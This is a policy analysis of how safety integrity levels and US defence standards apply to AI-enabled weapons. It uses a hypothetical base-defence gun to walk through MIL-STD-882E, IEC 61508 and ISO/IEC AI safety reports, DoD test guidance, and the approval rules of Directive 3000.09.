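A programme can fall short of the specified level of rigour if a higher authority accepts the risk. If it skips some of the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that the higher authority can accept the risk. A representative of the system's future users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The department keeps a record of this, but an outsider who knows only the index cannot tell whether the programme did the work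 or the authority accepted the risk.

This method does have an advantage for publication, because anyone can look up the gun's index in the public tables without learning anything an attacker could use. But the index gives no failure rate. According to slides from NDIA, the US defence industry association, the table also doesn't detail the specific tasks or the evidence they should produce. An ally can't easily convert the result into another standard's grades either. Even for the car industry's ISO 26262, LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find no direct alignment between its risk levels and those of MIL-STD-882E.

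The tables date from 2012 and remain in use. The latest version of the standard, Change 1, is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that this version added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programmes include measures against such harm among their safety requirements. She lists no changes to the tables. The additions on civilian harm fit the standard awkwardly because it covers "mishaps", which it defines as unintentional, while civilian harm in war can also result from an attack that went as planned.

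A successor, MIL-STD-882F, has been under discussion for some time. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that the new edition still needed approval. A local supplement to the Air Force's safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), was still applying Change 1 in May 2026. It labels the control categories A to E and treats "serious" software risks as "high". Two American programmes may therefore use different grades under the same standard, so a ministry that publishes a grade should name the version it used.

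### Problems with machine learning

Both methods work best when engineers can define the safety function exactly. A controller meant to close a valve above a stated pressure either does so or doesn't. "Hold fire on friendly aircraft" is much less clear, because friendly aircraft might include an ambulance helicopter with a broken radio or an ally's drone. Developers of a classifier usually supply examples instead of a definition, and testers can count an error only if somebody has decided what the right answer was. Analysing the code also helps less, because the program that runs a neural network may be short and free of bugs while the network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned weights, mistakes one type of helicopter for a drone.

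Conditions also change after approval. Suppose a war begins and friendly aircraft enter the gun's arc 50 times a year instead of once every two years. With the same software and failure probability of 0.002, the expected rate of accidents rises from one every 1,000 years to one every ten years. The wartime aircraft may also be new to the classifier, so the failure probability could rise too. Inge and Williams (2023), in *IEC 63187*, treat risk that changes with context as a characteristic of defence systems, which also combine parts from different suppliers, built to different standards and at different stages of their lives.

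A failure probability makes sense for a valve because no one is trying to make it fail. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern or radio signal that fools the gun can use it on every raid, and a failure that testers saw twice in a thousand trials may then happen almost every time. An attacker would most want to disguise drones as friendly aircraft. The gun would then hold its fire, which a safety integrity level for the hold-fire function would not count as a failure. The BSI draft tells analysts to consider malevolent acts when they list hazards, but it leaves most security requirements to other standards.

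Correlated failures are a problem even in ordinary engineering. The 61508 Association gives the example of a system with a second valve in case the first fails to close. By its formulas, two valves that fail independently would be almost 80 times as reliable as one. But if a tenth of the failures have a common cause and affect both valves at once, as the example assumes, two valves are only nine times as reliable as one.

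Two classifiers could easily have more in common than two valves, especially if they learned from images of the same few aircraft. Suppose the gun fires only if its camera and its radar both fail to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that each fails 4% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.16% of encounters, which is within the 0.2% limit. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the figure is 0.53%. The accident rate would then be more than two and a half times the tolerable rate, but the gun would still be in SIL 2. Every gun in the army may also run the same software, so a single fault can endanger every helicopter on the same day.

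### How standards and test guidance are responding

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, distinguishes three relationships between AI and safety functions. A safety function may contain AI, as when a learned classifier determines whether the gun holds fire. A safety function without AI may guard equipment that AI controls, as when the radio query blocks a shot the classifier selected. Engineers may also use AI to design a safety function, as when a model writes the code for the radio query.

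Guarding the AI with conventional equipment is the most promising arrangement for a government that wants to publish a level it can defend. Suppose the classifier wrongly selects 5% of the friendly aircraft that enter the arc. The radio query is then needed to prevent an accident only 0.025 times a year, so it can be allowed to fail up to 4% of the time, which is SIL 1. Testers need 59 failure-free trials of the classifier and 74 of the query, instead of 1,500 of a single function. This reduction is valid only if the two fail independently, which separate trials cannot show. Battle damage, for example, might both make a helicopter look unfamiliar and disable its radio.

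TR 5469 gives guidance, but its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will cover the same three arrangements and add the use of AI to verify safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, as the ISO/IEC project listing shows.

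The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. The BSI draft sorts software into technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II with the extra requirements of TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. A gun could therefore have a level for its processor and none for the network running on it, and a careless announcement could easily obscure the difference. The IEC closed voting on part 1 of the new edition on 13 November 2026, but the project listing still shows it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the second edition, from 2010, still applies.

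DIN's *Systems engineering* (2025) describes IEC 63187-1 as an adaptation of the IEC 61508 series for the defence industry. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, according to IEC's project listing, *Systems engineering*. The standard's developers have planned to let the parties to each programme agree on their own grades instead of using four fixed levels. This suits systems whose risks change with their use, but foreign readers would find the grades harder to compare.

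In the United States, the most detailed response is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual focuses on the quality of the evidence and contains no table of permitted failure rates. Developers repeat the training until the model reaches the performance specified in the programme's own requirements.

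Its most useful rule is that testers must have an independent set of test data that the developers never see, although the two groups may also share a set. No item in the independent set may appear in the training, validation or shared test data. The set must represent realistic operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those the model learned from, and it should grow over time. For the gun, testers might keep back recordings of a helicopter type missing from the supplier's images. The rule also helps with retraining, because each new version is tested on data that nobody has fitted it to.

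The Department of Defense manual addresses other weaknesses in the evidence. Planners must consider that training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the weapon and its operators, including the effects of compressing the model to fit on the weapon's computer. Tests of the model itself may include adversarial attacks. These steps don't produce a number like 0.002, but they would expose the problem with the gun that passed all its trials in clear weather.

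However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), though it says it will be updated once test methods for them mature. The director of operational test and evaluation can also approve exceptions for programmes the office oversees. The office that would check this work has lost most of its authorised civilian posts.

The Department of Defense has separate guidance for testing during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which it cleared for public release. The responsible office, known as DTE&A, acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The office is also writing a guidebook for autonomous systems.

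*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations for governments, goes further on some of these points. It recommends new testing before every redeployment to a different environment, which would apply when the army moves the gun to the busy base. For systems that contain generative AI, it recommends keeping errors in critical functions within "negligible limits" that have been specified and tested. It also asks states to consider publishing their criteria for deciding how rigorous testing must be and how severe an accident would be. The United States already publishes both kinds of criteria in MIL-STD-882E.

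### The argument that AI is weakening safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that AI companies and organisations working on "AI safety" are eroding the limits that defence and other dangerous industries have long accepted. They trace those limits to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

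No comparable decision exists for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own thresholds, which they justify by citing competition with China. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term "safety case". In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case shows that the system stays within it. They say DeepMind's framework reverses this order by deriving a target from the safety case. An official who sees the term may assume that the system has met a military standard.

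The paper makes a similar objection to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can identify targets. The paper criticises the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI, for choosing general capability evaluations over established safety methods.

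Some politicians think delay is the greater danger. In a speech in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and called for reliable power plants and chip factories instead. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Vance's argument is stronger in war than in the power industry, because drones can kill people at a base while it waits four years for a perfectly tested gun.

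The Pentagon's test manual supports both sides. It requires realistic tests of a particular system in its intended use, as Khlaaf and Myers West want. But it leaves out generative AI, the technology that worries them most, and sets no common threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West also have stronger evidence that definitions have changed and deployments have been hurried than that any armed force has relaxed a published limit.

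The older limits were set in a less orderly way than the argument implies. According to slides from 2005 in the NDIA archive, a committee chose the probability figures in earlier editions of MIL-STD-882. The figure of one in a million came from the munitions field, where it had "seemed unapproachable". The process was not a democratic deliberation about acceptable deaths, but the committee did put its figures in a standard that outsiders could read and criticise.

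It is harder to settle whether the system should be judged against human performance. Suppose soldiers using the manual mode fire on one friendly aircraft in every 100 they encounter, and the automatic mode does so once in 250. The automatic mode would save lives, but it would fail the limit of one in 500. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. They have a point, since one bad update could affect every gun, while soldiers' mistakes are scattered. Even so, a ministry might reasonably decide to field the automatic mode. It could then openly raise the tolerable rate and explain why, and a published level would make it harder to relax the limit unnoticed.

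### What a published level leaves out

An outsider can learn from a published level for the hold-fire function that the ministry has identified at least one hazard, and roughly how reliable it requires the protection to be. The level does not include the list of hazards, so the ministry might have set SIL 2 for friendly aircraft and forgotten about shells landing in a nearby village. The level also does not show whose safety counts. A neighbouring state would probably read "friendly aircraft" as excluding its own, so it would learn more from a level for holding fire on any aircraft with people aboard. The ministry still needs a separate requirement for stopping drones, because a gun that never fires would meet any hold-fire requirement.

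A better-protected gun can have a lower published level, so the levels are not a ranking. In the design with the radio query, for example, the query needed only SIL 1 because the classifier had already removed most of the risk. Nor is a gun SIL 2 because a supplier claims to have a "SIL 2 camera". The BSI draft can apply to part of a safety function, but it does not provide a final level for that part.

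The assumed conditions matter as much as the level. Readers need to know how often the ministry expects friendly aircraft, and whether the tolerable rate applies to one gun or to all of them. At one accident per gun every 1,000 years, an army with 200 guns should expect one every five years. According to the NDIA slides, edition C of the American standard, MIL-STD-882, did not specify whether its figures applied to one item or the whole fleet, while edition D applied them to individual items.

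A system can keep the same safety integrity level (SIL) even when the evidence for it is weak. The 61508 Association first calculates that its pressure-protection system reduces risk by a factor of 777. Allowing for more shared failures among the sensors and some other components lowers the figure to 717, and also allowing for maintenance checks that miss some faults lowers it to 295. All three results are SIL 2, although the estimated failure probability more than doubles between the first and the last.

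A ministry could fix most of these omissions in a few lines. For the gun, it could publish "SIL 2 on demand for holding fire on any crewed aircraft", with the tolerable rate per gun, the expected number of encounters and a requirement to reassess the level if traffic increases. It could also state whether the evidence came from live trials, simulation or analysis, and whether the developers had seen the test data. The traffic estimate reveals little, because anyone living near the base can count the helicopters.

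It is unclear whether any military has published a safety integrity level for an AI system. None of the standards and manuals described above assigns one to a particular weapon. In February 2026 Goussac and Boulanin were still urging states to tell suppliers publicly what error rates they would accept, which suggests that few states had published even such general figures.

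## Approvers and triggers in the US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons and lists the features that make their approval necessary, though it doesn't set an error rate either. Its wording is specific enough for an outsider to work out how the Department of Defense would probably classify the base-defence gun.

The latest public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023, and the deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 date. An unpublished successor may exist, because the same list includes directives that readers can open only with a department certificate, including one on defence against small drones.

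### Purpose, scope and definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense wrote the directive to assign responsibility for autonomy in weapons and to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If the gun shot down a friendly helicopter, that would be an unintended engagement.

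The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design through use, including those that jam radios rather than fire bullets. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (for example, along a wire), and systems that are not weapons. A separate decision-support system that recommends targets may therefore fall outside the directive, although the same function inside a weapon is covered. CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands other weapons.

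States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international talks, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, so the directive's definition applies only to the department. The glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a weapon with fairly simple electronics can meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s and arguably qualifies.

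An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. Because the gun has a stop button, its automatic mode is operator-supervised rather than semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, decide which of the selected targets to hit first, time the shot and guide a missile to its target. A missile that locks on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, but only if its crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets they selected.

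A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. The glossary explicitly excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank, although Just Security only infers from the glossary's examples that broad categories might not qualify. A gun is semi-autonomous if the operator marks twelve approaching drones and lets it shoot them in any order, but autonomous if the operator tells it to shoot any drone of that model for the next hour, because the gun is then selecting the targets.

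A weapon's classification depends on its intended use as well as its abilities. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can carry out a whole attack by themselves. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A drone used that way can count as semi-autonomous.

### Requirements that apply without a senior review

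The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Because the requirement includes commanders and refers to the use of force rather than to each shot, a commander who decides when and where to switch on the gun's automatic mode could supply part of that judgment.

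The directive does not require an operator to approve every attack, and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack without that approval. A department official gave a different impression in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon completes engagements within the time and area its commanders intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For example, if a commander authorises the gun to defend the airspace within two kilometres of the base for an hour, it should not fire at a drone three kilometres away, or at any drone after the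 hour is up.

Later changes to the weapon need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states". The gun's states might include searching, tracking and firing. If an update let the gun go straight from searching to firing, the director of operational test and evaluation could order new trials of the whole weapon. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This would help if an enemy discovered a paint pattern that fooled the classifier.

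The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not state them. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so a gun that never fired would not be ideal. For system safety, the directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, so the gun's criticality index under that standard would be part of the safety work.

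Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The display should show which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take itself. A screen that looked the same in manual and automatic mode would probably not meet this requirement.

The military services must arrange a legal review when they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers must consider domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. If the weapon uses AI, the department's five ethical principles from 2020 also apply:

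- People remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- Each AI capability has defined uses, and testing for those uses continues throughout its life.
- People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### Which weapons need senior review

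An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits one of the exemptions. The directive includes a flow chart, which amounts to these questions:

1. Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or do the armed forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that engages only materiel, and does it defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks?
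3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that engages only materiel, and does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against materiel?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon goes through the department's ordinary acquisition rules. Otherwise it needs senior review. Materiel means military equipment, as opposed to people. A time-critical attack leaves defenders little time to respond, and in a saturation attack, more targets arrive than defenders could handle one by one.

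The chart shortens the exemptions, so a programme manager also has to read the policy. The exemption for defending installations applies only to static, local defence, although the weapon may be elsewhere if a network connects it to the defences. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels applies only when they are operationally deployed. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so the gun's manual mode does not exempt its automatic one.

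Someone still has to apply these definitions to each weapon. The directive requires the department's acquisition guidance to include a rule that officials document each exemption, which they should do before formal development and again before fielding. This leaves a record inside the department, but the directive does not require officials to publish it.

A system that has passed senior review must go through it again if a new version differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures an enemy might use. The directive does not define "substantially". A monthly update that improved the gun's recognition of one type of drone might fall within the existing approval, while one that added a new class of targets probably would not. A new version outside the original approval needs senior review before formal development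 and again before fielding.

If the army modifies a weapon that has never had a senior review, such as a gun that previously fired only on an operator's command, officials check whether the new version fits an exemption. Field commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

### Who approves, and what they verify

Before formal development, a weapon that needs senior review must have approval from all three of these officials:

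- the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering
- the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer

Before fielding, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary as an approver, and the other two must approve again. The programme cannot proceed unless all three approve, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

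The directive gives the three officials a common list of points to verify at each stage, without dividing the points between them.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the forces plan to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and tactics allow appropriate judgment and lawful use |
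| Limits on engagements | The weapon stays within the time and area its commanders intend, or stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of them | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design addresses safety, tampering and cybersecurity | The protections are in place, and a monitoring system covers changes in environment, data and use |
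| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy actions | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
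| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Officials therefore approve development largely on the basis of designs and plans, but they need evidence that the finished weapon works before they approve fielding. For the gun, they might first see a plan to fly helicopters past it at night, and they would need the results of that test before approving it for fielding.

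Only the list for formal development has a separate item for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive requires both reviews for weapons that the department develops and then fields. If the army instead bought a complete gun from an ally, the officials approving the purchase would apparently use only the fielding list, which has no separate item for the risk of shells landing in a nearby village. The legal review might still cover that risk.

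The approvers are senior but not independent of the department's programmes. Two oversee research and acquisition, so they have an interest in delivering weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation and the general counsel, whose jobs involve finding problems, are not approvers, but they send representatives to the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the approvers.

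The working group also includes representatives of the under secretaries, the chief digital and AI officer and four parts of the Joint Staff. Every member must be a federal employee or serve on active duty, so a supplier's staff cannot join. When a service asks, the group advises whether a weapon needs senior review and how to deal with potential problems. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that the group helps gather the information senior leaders need, but that those leaders still make the decision (Breaking Defense, 2023).

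### Early research and experiments

The senior review does not cover early research. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start detailed engineering. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, once developers have matured the main technologies and reduced the technical risks.

A laboratory could therefore build a version of the gun that selects people as targets and fire it at dummies on a test range before the three officials had approved anything. The general design and testing requirements would still apply. An outsider who knew only that the department was experimenting with such a gun could not conclude that senior officials had agreed to develop it.

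Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, but a prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it on operations. The army would therefore still need the review if it used the gun to defend a real base, even if it called the gun a demonstration.

### Three versions of the base-defence gun

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the gun for a staffed base. No earlier approval covers it, and its automatic mode means that it is not purely semi-autonomous. It is still exempt from senior review because it is operator-supervised, engages materiel and provides local, static defence of an "installation with personnel" against drone swarms, which count as time-critical or saturation attacks. A country that required a minister to approve every automatic mode would have a stricter trigger.

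Small changes to the facts could reverse this result. If the same gun defended a remote radar station with no people in it, the exemption would not apply because of the words "with personnel". The supervision also has to work in practice. If the gun fires two seconds after selecting a target and the operator takes four seconds to recognise a helicopter, the operator cannot stop the gun in time. It would be difficult to call the loss of a helicopter and its crew an acceptable level of damage, so the gun might not qualify as operator-supervised. A longer delay before firing could solve this, but would make the gun less effective against fast drones.

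The army then puts the gun on a vehicle and leaves it in automatic mode with no operator watching. The gun still shoots only at drones, but now it does so to protect the vehicle. Both exemptions for defending vehicles require operator supervision, whether or not the vehicle has a crew. The exemption for non-lethal force does not apply, because the gun fires bullets. This version therefore needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

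The exemption for deployed uncrewed vehicles depends on whether the weapon is "operator-supervised". A gun qualifies if someone at a distant command post can watch it and stop it in time. The radio link matters because operators must be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the glossary counts jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. If jamming disabled the stop button while the gun kept firing, the gun would probably lose the exemption. Designers could prevent this by making the gun cease fire whenever it loses contact.

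If the army replaced the gun with a jammer that only cut drones' radio links, it would not need a supervisor to qualify for an exemption, because the jammer would use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The ordinary acquisition rules and the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons would still apply.

In the last version, the gun is back at the staffed base, defending it against attack under an operator's supervision, but new software lets the automatic mode select people as targets. People are not "materiel", so the gun needs senior review. Replacing the gun with a non-lethal sound weapon would not change this, because the exemption for non-lethal force also covers only materiel.

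Under the directive, the three officials at each stage could approve the altered gun if they could verify every item on their list, including human judgment, the risks to non-targets and compliance with the law of war. If the gun instead showed possible attackers to an operator, who selected each one before it fired, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. A gun aimed at people therefore needs senior review unless its targets are "selected by an operator", in which case ordinary approval is enough.

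A gun already approved by senior officials for use against drones would also need their approval again if the army wanted to add people to its targets, because its "intended target sets" would have changed substantially. This would apply even though the gun itself might look the same.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) was due to expire in November 2022 unless officials renewed or reissued it, but an administrative revision in 2017 removed that clause. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the 2023 version revised the policy without radically changing it. The basic definition of an autonomous weapon stayed almost the same. The new text dropped "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch points out that it defines an operator as a person.

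The 2023 directive made the procedure easier to follow by adding the flow chart, the working group and explicit rules on when a modified weapon must return for review. It also lengthened the 2012 approval lists, from five items to seven before formal development and from six to seven before fielding. The new requirements cover risks to non-targets, the AI ethical principles, monitoring after fielding and the ability to reprogram a weapon quickly.

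The U.S. Department of Defense originally required the same three officials to give approval before development and again before fielding: the Under Secretary for Policy; the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department later split the acquisition office in two, so different under secretaries now take part at the two stages. The Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman.

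The requirement for testing and training became less absolute. In 2012, they had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost their communications link. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits such weapons to targets that an operator has selected.

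The exemptions from senior review also changed. In 2012, they covered supervised weapons that defended staffed installations or crewed platforms and did not select people as targets. The 2023 version rewords the limit as "materiel targets" and adds networked defence and the defence of deployed vehicles and vessels without crews. Horowitz told reporters that the revision did not change the approval requirements. This is broadly true of the review itself, but fewer weapons now need it. The gun on an uncrewed vehicle with a remote supervisor would have needed senior review in 2012 but has been exempt since 2023. The revision makes no difference to the gun at the staffed base, which is exempt under both versions, or to the gun that selects people, which needs senior review under both.

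## How much clarity the directive provides

One stated aim of the 2023 revision was to end confusion about the directive. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters he wanted readers inside and outside the department to understand it the same way. Readers can now predict fairly reliably which weapons need senior review, but they still disagree about whether the directive forbids anything, how much human judgment it requires and whether it covers targeting software.

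### Whether the directive bans any weapons

Many people have mistaken the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons for a moratorium. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis for Lawfare, traces the mistake to the directive's ten-year lifespan. The department has to update, renew or cancel all its directives within ten years, but some observers took the time limit to mean that it was putting off such weapons. Kahn thinks the misreading helped give rise to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban.

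According to Kahn, some leaders inside the department treated the extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also recalls that many insiders thought the weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to believe that the department was stockpiling "killer robots in the basement". The same published policy had apparently led readers to opposite expectations about whether the department was pursuing these weapons.

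The Pentagon answered in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The text supports this, since it names no forbidden type of weapon and the flow chart sends every autonomous weapon either to the ordinary acquisition process or to senior officials who may approve it.

The revision tried to correct the belief that autonomous weapons are forbidden mainly by making the review easier to follow. Kahn hoped that the flow chart and the working group would demystify the process. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the directive, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, identifies two practical gaps that the new text closed. The old text did not tell the armed services where to send a request for review, and nothing in the acquisition process made them ask whether a weapon needed one. The new text names an office to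 receive requests and requires officials to document exemptions, which in effect makes them check whether a weapon needs review. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found it more helpful and saw no major new limits in it. Clearer directions are a sensible remedy, because officials who think autonomous weapons are forbidden will never submit one for approval.

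There is still a good argument that the directive forbids some weapons, since requiring weapons to meet certain conditions bans any that can't. Scharre concludes from the requirements on time and area that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". A solar-powered drone sent to attack enemy radars anywhere, for as long as it could fly, would not meet those requirements. Horowitz replies that the directive mostly collects conditions that every weapon must already meet. A weapon that no one could use lawfully would fail its legal review even without the directive.

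Human Rights Watch now reads the directive much as the Pentagon does, and objects to it for that reason. The group wants outright bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It points out that the directive allows both if the required officials approve.

The belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons has persisted since its revision. In May 2025 Horowitz still described it as a myth that slowed the adoption of these weapons. In July 2026 Just Security suggested that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. The text doesn't support that conclusion either, because it explains how a weapon gets authorised but doesn't list which weapons have been. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about specific cases, according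 to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

This phrase has not changed since 2012, and Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission there, which said that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

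According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than to each shot. Someone has to assess the surroundings before deploying the weapon.

Horowitz's best evidence for a flexible standard is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. An operator normally controls it, but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. A commander has authorised the gun's use, and the operator judges when the automatic mode is necessary. The Phalanx was built to stop such attacks, and it would be least useful against them if a person had to approve each target.

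Horowitz's other examples are hypothetical, and in each one the human decision is further removed from the strike. A pilot launches a missile whose AI seeker then finds the target, and nobody can call it back. A commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to destroy enemy bombers, and it launches its own missiles when it identifies them. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be harder to justify because it could meet many kinds of target in many settings. It would probably need close human oversight and a narrow set of missions. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield, since ships in open water, for example, are easier to identify than people in a city.

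How much supervision the base-defence gun needs depends on the setting. One commander might cancel all flights for an hour during a raid and then switch on the automatic mode. Another might leave the same mode on for a month at a base that ambulance helicopters use every day. Both have made a decision about the use of force, but the second base needs more supervision. A flexible standard lets officials demand an alert operator at the second base without requiring the same at the first.

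Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the directive explains neither what level is "appropriate" nor who will determine it. The group is right about the level. If one official thought a month of automatic operation was acceptable and another thought an hour was the limit, neither could prove the other wrong from the text. The objection about who decides is only partly fair, because the officials who conduct a senior review must check that the level is appropriate. For exempt weapons, such as the gun at the staffed base, the directive leaves the decision to the armed services and the ordinary acquisition process.

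Human Rights Watch would also prefer the word "control", which covers the physical ability to act as well as the mental judgment. The 2023 revision deleted several uses of the word, including one in a 2012 passage about failures that could lead to unauthorised people gaining control of a weapon. An unnamed official told campaigners that the department had made the change for technical accuracy, and because readers had asked how control differed from judgment. Horowitz adds that the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than is possible with many existing guided weapons, or with unguided ones such as artillery shells, which cannot be recalled after firing.

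The distinction between judgment and control matters in practice, however. A commander might carefully decide to launch Horowitz's missile and learn a minute later that an airliner had entered the area. The commander has exercised judgment but has no control over what happens next. An artillery crew has at least chosen where its shell will land.

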